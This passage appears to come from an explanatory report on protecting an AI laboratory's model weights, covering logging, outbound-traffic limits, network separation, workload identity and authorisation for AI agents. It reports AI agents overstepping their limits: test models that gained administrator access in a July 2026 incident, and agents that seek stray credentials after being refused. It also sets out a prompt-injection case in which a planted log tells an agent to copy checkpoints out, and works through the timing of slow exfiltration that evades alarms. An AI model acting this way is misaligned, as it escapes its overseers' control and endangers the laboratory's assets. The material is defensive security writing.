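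Microsoft keeps its central security logs for two years, while the Department for Work and Pensions requires at least 12 months for logs of shared accounts. The longer period suits an AI laboratory, because the LiteLLM attack of October 2026 started with a key that someone had published more than four months earlier.

Nobody can watch every recording, so the system has to pick out a few events for immediate attention:

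- an ordinary laptop tries to reach the gateway or the cluster's management address;
- a privileged session starts outside working hours or without a matching grant;
- somebody creates a credential or opens a new route through a firewall;
- somebody changes the recording settings, or the gateway stops sending entries;
- an account reads far more of the weight store than its task requires.

The department's standard requires staff or software to monitor the most critical operations within 15 minutes. In that time, a thief copying at the training job's speed could take a quarter of a 1-terabyte model. Alerts therefore need to be combined with limits that take effect automatically.

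The gateway is also a target. The Australian agency warns that small configuration mistakes can make it a liability, because it can reach systems across the whole organisation. The laboratory can run one gateway for the weight store and another for everything else, so that an intruder in the general gateway has no route to the weights.

### How fast the weights could leave

Copying one terabyte (1,000,000 megabytes) at 10 megabytes a second takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Limiting transfers to that speed gives the security team a day to notice a theft that would otherwise take about an hour.

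A thief can copy a model out faster by compressing it first. If the laboratory stores each weight in 16 bits and the thief rounds it to 4 bits, the file shrinks to a quarter of its size and the model may still work nearly as well. RAND cautiously assumed that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full file.

| Outbound limit | Full file (1 terabyte) | Rounded to a quarter | RAND's tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
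| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 2.9 days | 28 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 29 days | 12 days |

Under the 10-megabyte limit, a thief who starts just after the team leaves for the night could copy out the useful part of the weights before midnight. Compressing the weights first takes some computing power, but a training cluster has plenty.

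A patient thief can also stay well below the limit and hide in ordinary traffic. Suppose the laboratory's outbound traffic varies from day to day with a standard deviation of σ gigabytes, and the thief adds d gigabytes a day. After n days the thief has added nd in total, while the random variation in the total has grown only to σ√n. If the laboratory raises an alarm when the excess reaches three standard deviations, this happens when

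nd = 3σ√n, so n = 9σ²/d²

By the time the alarm goes off, the thief has taken nd = 9σ²/d gigabytes, so a slower thief takes more data. To take W gigabytes without setting off the alarm, the thief must keep the daily amount d below 9σ²/W, so the theft lasts at least W²/(9σ²) days.

If σ is 20 gigabytes and W is 100 gigabytes, the useful tenth of the model, the theft can take less than three days. If σ is 1 gigabyte, it takes about three years. Making normal traffic 20 times steadier lengthens the theft 400-fold because σ is squared in the formula. This is a strong reason to keep the weights on a network that sends almost nothing out. The calculation assumes that the laboratory knows its normal traffic accurately and that each day's variation is independent of the next, which is only roughly true of real networks.

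An allowlist, which names the only outside addresses that machines may contact, restricts where data can go as well as how fast. It works poorly if it includes a large public storage service, because a thief can open an account there. A private link to the laboratory's own storage account avoids this. Services for downloading software may also accept uploads, so the laboratory should allow only the direction it needs.

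Legitimate transfers are the hardest case. When the laboratory releases a model, it may have to copy the weights to three data centres, which would take three and a half days under a shared limit of 10 megabytes a second. Engineers would soon ask for an exception, and a permanent one would be a thief's best route out. The laboratory can instead open a fast, private route from one store to one named destination for each release, with a second person's approval, and close it afterwards. Because the laboratory knows the model's size in advance, it could easily notice an extra 100 gigabytes on that route.

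### OpenAI's network in 2024 and 2026

In June 2024, OpenAI described a research environment that followed much of this pattern. Staff reached it through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into a private network. The environment blocked outbound internet traffic except to a predefined list of destinations, and private links to cloud services kept that list short. Some riskier tasks ran inside gVisor, software that puts an extra barrier between a program and the machine it runs on. OpenAI withheld details of how it detects intruders, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly it would notice a leak.

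A month earlier, OpenAI had explained why it did not simply promise an air gap, the complete separation of a system from other networks. It considered the term too vague for AI services, which are useful only when people can reach them. OpenAI wanted its most sensitive systems to be able to work without any connection to untrusted networks, including the internet. It also acknowledged that somebody has to manage these systems, so the management network needs the same isolation. If a laboratory disconnects its cluster but leaves the management network open to ordinary laptops, an attacker could still reach the cluster through that network.

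OpenAI announced stricter rules on 18 August 2026. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the rules were not a direct reaction to July's Hugging Face incident specifically. OpenAI had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a critical cybersecurity risk.

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any program that runs code written by a model. It also redesigned its network controls so that taking over one program, or one service that supports it, is not enough to reach the internet or another internal network. An intruder would have to defeat at least two barriers.

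Removing shared services matters because two barriers are much weaker together if they depend on the same service. Suppose each barrier has a 2% chance of failing against a given attack. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.04% of the time. If an attacker also has a 1% chance of defeating both by taking over a service they share, the figure rises to about 1.04%, which is 26 times as high. OpenAI did not say which shared services it removed, or how many.

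The company is also improving its collection of security logs and using its own models to test the boundaries with simulated attacks. Continuous tests suit a research network, where a new experiment can open a new route. OpenAI's redesign had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August a significant number of other workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. Some of that delay came from new monitoring and alignment checks rather than network separation, but it does suggest that separation is easier to build before a cluster is running many workloads.

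### Microsoft's figures

Microsoft has published more numbers on separation than most companies, as part of its Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve its own security. By November 2025, it required a locked-down device for all access to its production systems. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives these figures for July 2026:

| Measure | July 2026 | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
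| User and device pairs with phishing-resistant login | 99.97% | 99.6% with multi-factor login, November 2025 |
| Isolation of credentials that could cross between environments | 98.7% | About 94% in April 2025, 98% in November |
| Resources that no longer allow public access | Over 732,000 | "Thousands" in November 2025 |
| Build pipelines unable to use unapproved package sources | 83% | Not comparable |
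| Active detections for suspicious behaviour | Over 350 | Over 250 in November 2025 |

The second row is the closest to the clean-source principle. A credential that works in two environments lets an intruder in the weaker one control the stronger one. The share of credentials that Microsoft had not yet isolated fell from about 6% to 1.3% in 15 months. An attacker still needs only one, and the percentage does not distinguish credentials that open a test server from those that open a directory of every employee.

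In November 2025, Microsoft had about 1.1 million resources behind a new network perimeter in learning mode, which observes traffic before the perimeter's rules are enforced, and only around 500,000 in enforced mode. The July post describes network isolation "scaling across 1 million resources" without separating the two modes, so the number in enforced mode could be much smaller.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly complete and twelve with significant progress. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). If that number has not changed, ten fall into none of these groups. By April 2025, Microsoft had put in work equivalent to 34,000 engineers for 11 months. A small laboratory cannot match that, but it has far fewer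 old systems to separate.

These figures measure only how widely Microsoft has applied its controls. Measuring how often the controls stopped an intruder would require results from simulated attacks or a comparison of incidents before and after Microsoft applied them.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up only months old, entered Anthropic's business systems under a programme that pays outside researchers to find flaws. Its AI agents exploited weaknesses in software that Anthropic, like many other companies, buys for sales and administration. Inc. Russia, a business magazine citing the Washington Post, reported that the agents got in within 12 hours.

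Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, exposing contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. It said Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. It also informed federal officials, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

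Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of failing to disclose everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both claims about Cathedral's conduct could be true, since a researcher can read very little data and still leave some of it out of the report.

Both companies have something to gain. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to companies and the US government, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) calls an alarming report its best brochure. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, as TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* notes. Alex Stamos, security chief of another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and considered them serious. He thought Anthropic could have done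 much better with its outside suppliers.

The intrusion is modest evidence that Anthropic had separated its business systems from its models. Cathedral first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software without success, then got into the suppliers' software in hours. According to TechRadar, however, human researchers made the first attempt and AI agents made the second, so the change of attacker may explain some of the difference in speed.

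It is much weaker evidence that the boundary around the weights would hold. Neither company has described an attempt to cross from the business systems to the weights, and Cathedral may not have made one, since it says it limited its access. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. But Cathedral had already read salaries and transcripts by then, and a thief with as much time in a weight store could have copied a model.

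Isolating the cluster does not protect sensitive information held in a laboratory's business systems, such as training methods that engineers discuss in Slack. In 2023, an intruder reached OpenAI's internal messaging and stole details of how its technology was designed, without entering the systems where the company builds its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

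Infobae reports another intrusion, in which three researchers from Hacktron AI started with a booby-trapped image on OpenAI's public developer forum in July 2026 and reached the company's internal code repository in under 72 hours, for less than $3,000 in AI usage. A code repository is closer to the models than a payroll system is, because build pipelines install what the repository contains, although Infobae groups this intrusion with Cathedral's case as attacks that never touched a model. The report does not establish whether the researchers could have changed any code or only read it.

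Even a payroll system can give someone indirect control of a cluster. The Department for Work and Pensions requires its privileged accounts to be tied to staff records, so that an account is created automatically when somebody joins or changes job and removed automatically when that person leaves. This closes forgotten accounts quickly, but an intruder who can add a fictitious engineer to the staff records might receive a real account, with whatever access the job title brings. Anthropic has not said whether the human resources systems that Cathedral reached can create accounts. A laboratory can keep the benefit and avoid most of the risk by using staff records to remove privileged access automatically, but never to grant it.

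## Credentials for training jobs, pipelines and AI agents

A training job has no staff record and cannot touch a hardware key, but the weight store must still verify which job is sending a request. Storing a password beside the program would bring back the problem of protecting the first credential. Laboratories can avoid this with workload identity, in which a platform gives a running program an identity so that it needs no stored password.

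### From a running program to a credential

The platform that starts a program already has a record of its name, its machine and the software image it came from. Workload identity turns that record into a credential:

1. The scheduler starts the program.
2. The platform signs a short statement of these facts, with an expiry time and an intended recipient.
3. The program sends the statement to an issuer, such as the cloud account's token service.
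4. The issuer checks the signature with the platform's public key and looks for a rule that matches the facts. A rule might give one storage role to one named job.
5. If a rule matches, the issuer returns a credential that lasts perhaps an hour and covers only the resources in that role.
6. The program repeats the exchange before the credential expires.

An attacker who copies the program's files gets no lasting secret, but one who can run code inside the program can still request credentials as the program does.

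The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard for identifying programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists the pair as one way to identify AI agents as well as ordinary programs. A SPIFFE identity looks like a web address, with the organisation's name first and the program's name after it. SPIRE runs a helper on each machine. When a program requests its identity, the helper gets the program's details from the operating system or the cluster, compares them with a register, and returns a short-lived certificate or token. The machine must first prove its own identity, for example with a document signed by the cloud company. SPIFFE only establishes which program is making a request, so the credential store needs its own rules about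 what that program may do.

Kubernetes has a built-in equivalent. It runs programs in units called pods, and its API server signs a token for each pod's service account. The token normally lasts about an hour, and the machine running the pod replaces it before it expires. Deleting the pod makes the API server reject the token, but an outside service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires. Older clusters stored service-account tokens with no expiry date, and a laboratory should search for any that remain.

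A build pipeline often runs on one company's systems and changes systems at another. Federation lets the second company's systems accept signed identity statements from the first. For instance, GitHub can sign a token that names a build's repository and branch. The laboratory's cloud account checks the token and returns temporary credentials for one role, so nobody has to save a cloud key in the pipeline's settings.

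The matching rule is the usual weak point. If it accepts every branch, anyone who can add code to an experimental branch can use the deployment role. If it checks only that GitHub signed the token, a stranger's pipeline could qualify. Even with a precise rule, anyone who can edit the pipeline file on the approved branch can use the role indirectly.

### One job, one dataset, one checkpoint folder

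Suppose the invented laboratory names its three-week training run "run-17" and gives the job its own role:

| Resource | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| The run's dataset | Read | Change or delete |
| The run's checkpoint folder | Create new files | Read, overwrite or delete |
| All other storage | Nothing | Everything |

An intruder inside run-17 could copy the dataset and add false checkpoints, but could not download earlier checkpoints or reach another team's models. Because overwriting is banned, the laboratory could go back to a checkpoint from before the intrusion.

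The role does not protect the weights in the training machines' memory, because the job needs them there to train. Only limits on outbound traffic can stop an intruder from sending those weights out. An administrator of a training machine can usually also take the credentials of every job on it, so run-17 should not share machines with experimental work.

The platform also confirms only which program is running, not whether its code is safe. If someone alters the training code before the run starts, the altered job still gets the same credential. Permission to submit a job under run-17's identity therefore matters as much as the role.

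### Fifty jobs with one credential

When every job uses the same service account, which many teams find easier, an intruder in any one job can reach the resources of all of them. If 50 jobs each need a different dataset and a different checkpoint folder, the shared credential has to cover 100 resources, whereas a separate credential for each job would cover only 2.

Sharing one credential among 50 jobs also raises the chance of theft. If each job independently has a 0.1% chance of an intrusion in a given week, the chance that an intruder gets the shared credential is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. Because that credential opens all 100 resources, the expected number exposed is 4.9 a week. With separate credentials that each open two resources, the expected number is 50 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.1 a week, which is 49 times lower.

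Sharing a credential weakens speed limits in the same way. If each of 50 jobs may move 280 megabytes a second, the limit on their shared credential has to be 14 gigabytes a second. If that credential can read checkpoints, as it must when some of the jobs restart from them, a thief could use it to copy a 1-terabyte model in about 71 seconds. With a separate limit for each job, the copy would take about an hour.

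When 50 jobs share one credential, the store's log contains the same account name for all of them. After a theft, investigators would have to match times and network addresses to find the source. Revoking the credential would also stop the other 49 jobs, so investigators might leave it working while they looked. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026), a blog post on AI agents, warns that sharing credentials creates accountability gaps whether people or agents do it.

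Kubernetes tokens contain the pod's name as well as the service account's, which helps trace actions to a particular pod. But permissions belong to the service account, so the laboratory needs a separate account for each group of jobs that should have different access.

### AI agents as administrators

Run-17 executes the same program for three weeks, so an engineer can list the access it needs in advance. An AI agent that administers infrastructure chooses each command after reading the result of the previous one, and some of what it reads may come from an attacker.

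Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a job failed, and an attacker has planted text in the job's error log instructing the agent to copy the checkpoint folder to an outside address. This is called prompt injection. If the agent obeys, the weight store receives an ordinary request with a valid credential. The agent becomes a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone else.

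*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a failure of authorisation. It argues that the damage depends on what the agent is permitted to do, however clever the planted instructions are. Training can make a model less likely to obey these instructions, but attackers can keep trying. If an agent obeys 2% of them and each attempt is independent, the chance that it obeys at least one of 50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

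An agent can also exceed its task without an outside attacker. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, models under test gained administrator access with the help of shared or overly broad credentials, though some narrowly limited credentials still restricted what they could do.

A laboratory can give an agent access in three main ways:

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | What the log contains | Main weakness |
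|---|---|---|---|
| Its owner's credentials | Everything the owner can do | The owner's name for both of them | A hijacked agent has all her access |
| Its own role | Whatever its usual tasks need | The agent's name, and perhaps the owner's | The access remains between tasks |
| A credential for one approved action | One change to one target | The approval, the request and the result | Every action needs a check |

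Agents on developers' laptops commonly use their owner's credentials because this requires no setup. NIST objects that the agent can then impersonate the user and act with broad access. Just-in-time access makes this worse if it attaches a role to the whole account, as Microsoft's service does. An engineer who activates cluster-admin for her own two-hour task may also give that role to her agent.

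An agent with its own role can have less access than its owner. AWS recommends a cap on the permissions of every agent's role, short-lived credentials, and organisation-wide rules that help prevent agents from taking on human roles. When an agent acts for a user, its token can include her identity, so other services apply her permissions without the agent holding her credentials. If a service requires both the agent's role and the user's permissions to allow an action, a junior engineer cannot use an agent with a powerful role to do something she could not do herself.

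Limiting an agent's permissions is harder when agents hand work to other agents. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service that Surapani and colleagues examined, one agent calls another under the permissions of its role, not a narrower set for the subtask. An agent that only has to summarise a log may therefore have more access than it needs.

Surapani and colleagues recommend choosing the arrangement according to risk. For them, narrow tokens and a log are enough for low-risk reading. The server should check medium-risk operations against the context of both the agent and the user, and a person should approve deletions, deployments and permission changes. In the laboratory, the five actions that define the privileged scope would all belong in this last group, even though copying weights is technically a read.

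### The Sovereign Execution Broker

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a prototype that authorises one action at a time. The agent has no credential that can change production systems. To delete a failed job, it would go through these steps:

1. The agent proposes an exact change, such as deleting one named job.
2. A separate admission service checks the proposal against the organisation's rules. If it passes, the service signs a certificate containing the action, the target, the parameters and the state of the system at that time.
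3. The agent submits the certificate with its request to the broker.
4. The broker checks both, and marks the certificate as used before it does anything else.
5. The broker obtains a short-lived credential, makes the change itself, and signs a record of the outcome.

All eight of the broker's checks have to pass:

| Check | Example of a request that fails |
|---|---|
| Signature | Somebody altered the certificate |
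| Match | The certificate covers one job and the request names another |
| Time | The certificate expired a minute ago |
| Policy version | The organisation has changed its rules since approval |
| Revocation | An administrator has cancelled outstanding certificates |
| Drift | An engineer has restarted the job since approval |
| Replay | The agent has already used this certificate |
| Enforceability | Nothing on the route can enforce one of the certificate's limits |

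The drift check compares the relevant parts of the system now with their state at approval, and refuses if the difference exceeds a set tolerance. In He and Yu's example, an agent has permission to open a firewall port for a section of the network. If somebody shuts that section down before the agent acts, the broker refuses. To revoke certificates, the broker uses a single counter. Each certificate contains the counter's value at signing, so raising the counter by one cancels every unused certificate at once.

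Some cloud services cannot limit a credential to exact parameters, such as one port number, so the request has to pass through a proxy that compares its contents with the certificate. The credentials also last longer than the action. He and Yu give lifetimes of 15 minutes on AWS, the shortest that AWS allows, and 60 seconds on Kubernetes. The 60-second figure is surprising because Kubernetes has normally refused to issue tokens that last less than ten minutes.

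The researchers ran the broker on AWS and measured 5,000 requests in each configuration. The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 137 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change, although the paper's conclusion gives 195 milliseconds for AWS. At 137 milliseconds each, 50 actions would take about seven extra seconds. These times exclude the admission service, which could take far longer if a person or another AI model has to judge the proposal.

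In the security tests, the broker refused all 1,000 bad requests in each of nine scenarios, including altered, reused and outdated certificates. This is good evidence that the checks work as written, but weaker evidence that the broker would stop a determined attacker, because repeating a bad request against a fixed check tends to produce the same result. The tests did not include an AI agent searching for a way round the broker.

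Revocation took 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 at most, because the broker fetched the counter every five seconds. At the broker's highest measured rate of 820 Kubernetes requests a second, about 4,300 changes could go through in 5.2 seconds. With no tolerance for drift, the broker also refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. Some of the refused requests were probably still safe, because even a change to a label or description could trigger a refusal.

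He and Yu sketch a proof that an agent cannot change production without a valid certificate. The proof depends on the other systems rejecting every change that does not come through the broker, so one forgotten key with write access would invalidate the argument. The broker also cannot detect harmful changes, and will carry them out if the admission service signs them.

For an AI laboratory, the most important gap is that the broker controls only changes. Agents can still read the systems they work on, and copying weights requires only read access. The laboratory would have to exclude weight stores from the agents' ordinary read access and send any request to read them through the broker too. The broker would belong near the top of the privileged scope, because whoever controls it can make any change it can make. If it fails, every agent stops. The broker is part of the OpenKedge system,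 and He and Yu are affiliated with OpenKedge.io.

### Gaps in agent authorisation

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and assessed ten kinds of mechanism against seven requirements for controlling agents. They found the least progress on limiting what an agent can learn or do by combining tools that it is allowed to use separately. Every mechanism met this requirement only partly or not at all.

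An agent in the laboratory might have permission to read training settings, read experiment results and post in a staff chat. Each permission is harmless alone, but together they let the agent post an accurate description of a secret training method. RAND's example of an operation that returns one weight at a time poses a similar problem, because checking each request separately misses what the requests reveal together. He and Yu's broker does not solve this problem, since it evaluates one certificate at a time.

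There is also no standard place to check an agent's actions. Several research systems can block a call before it runs, but no standard ensures that every call passes through one of them. In the case of the planted log message, the software that runs the agent can record that the idea of copying the folder came from an error log, but the agent may find a way around that software. The weight store can refuse any request that reaches it, but the request carries only a valid credential. The laboratory therefore needs a check in both places, and the agent's software has to pass the origin of the request to the weight store.

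Controls also weaken when work crosses between organisations, because each organisation usually verifies only its own part of the chain. Surapani and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their environments, though they warn that such surveys may have selection bias. Much of the research they reviewed is in preprints, and two of the researchers assigned the ratings, so the comparison can help identify where work is missing but doesn't measure how secure these systems are.

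### NIST's work since February 2026

In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents. They asked how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action, and how to link that action to the person who authorised it. One proposed use was software deployment pipelines that include AI agents. The project's first stage would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources.

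The paper drew more than 600 responses. In an August blog post, NIST used them to list common mistakes, including long-lived keys, broad permissions and too much reliance on human approval. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with a person involved when the stakes are high. The agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

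These principles favour giving an agent its own role, or a credential for one action, over letting it borrow credentials. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still inviting comments on a rolling basis in November, according to the centre's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

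### When nobody can list an agent's needs

One of the concept paper's questions was how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". An agent investigating why training has slowed down may need access to the scheduler's logs, the network settings or the storage system's records, depending on what it finds first.

A laboratory could build a list of permissions from the logs of earlier tasks. If the list has a 99% chance of covering each step of a new task, and the steps are independent, an agent would complete a 50-step task without being denied a permission only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Raising this to 95% would require a 99.9% chance of covering each step. Engineers would be tempted to achieve that by granting far more permissions than most tasks need.

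Just-in-time access can avoid this problem. The agent starts with an identity that proves which program it is but allows almost nothing, and requests further permissions as the task develops. Surapani and colleagues describe a procedure of this kind that was added in July 2026 to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools. When a server refuses a request because the agent's permissions are too narrow, the agent can apply for broader ones.

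If a person has to answer every such request, they soon start approving carelessly. NIST compares this to attacks that send a user login prompts until the user tires and accepts one. Automatically approving low-risk read requests would leave the engineer to decide only on steps that meet one of the five criteria for privileged scope.

Another proposal is to have a model translate the engineer's instructions into a list of permissions before work begins. Surapani and colleagues point out that this is circular because the model would be writing the rules that govern it, and a planted instruction could widen the permissions. An engineer could review the list first but would have to understand what each permission allows.

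People can also write permission templates for common tasks. A template for diagnosing a failed job might let the agent only read that job's logs and restart it. Templates are easier to check than a permission list that a model writes afresh each time, but they will not fit unusual tasks. For those, the agent can experiment in a sandbox that contains no real credentials, then submit a change to the laboratory's infrastructure code for a person to review, so it never needs administrative access to the live cluster.

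An agent may keep trying after it is refused access. NIST warns that agents can try several routes to a goal, and may exploit flaws or use forgotten credentials to gain more privilege. Narrow permissions therefore work only if the laboratory removes stray keys from the files and machines an agent can reach. The laboratory should also examine what an agent does after each refusal. The template is probably too narrow if the agent asks for a permission that engineers regularly approve. If the agent starts searching for other credentials, the laboratory should suspend its identity.
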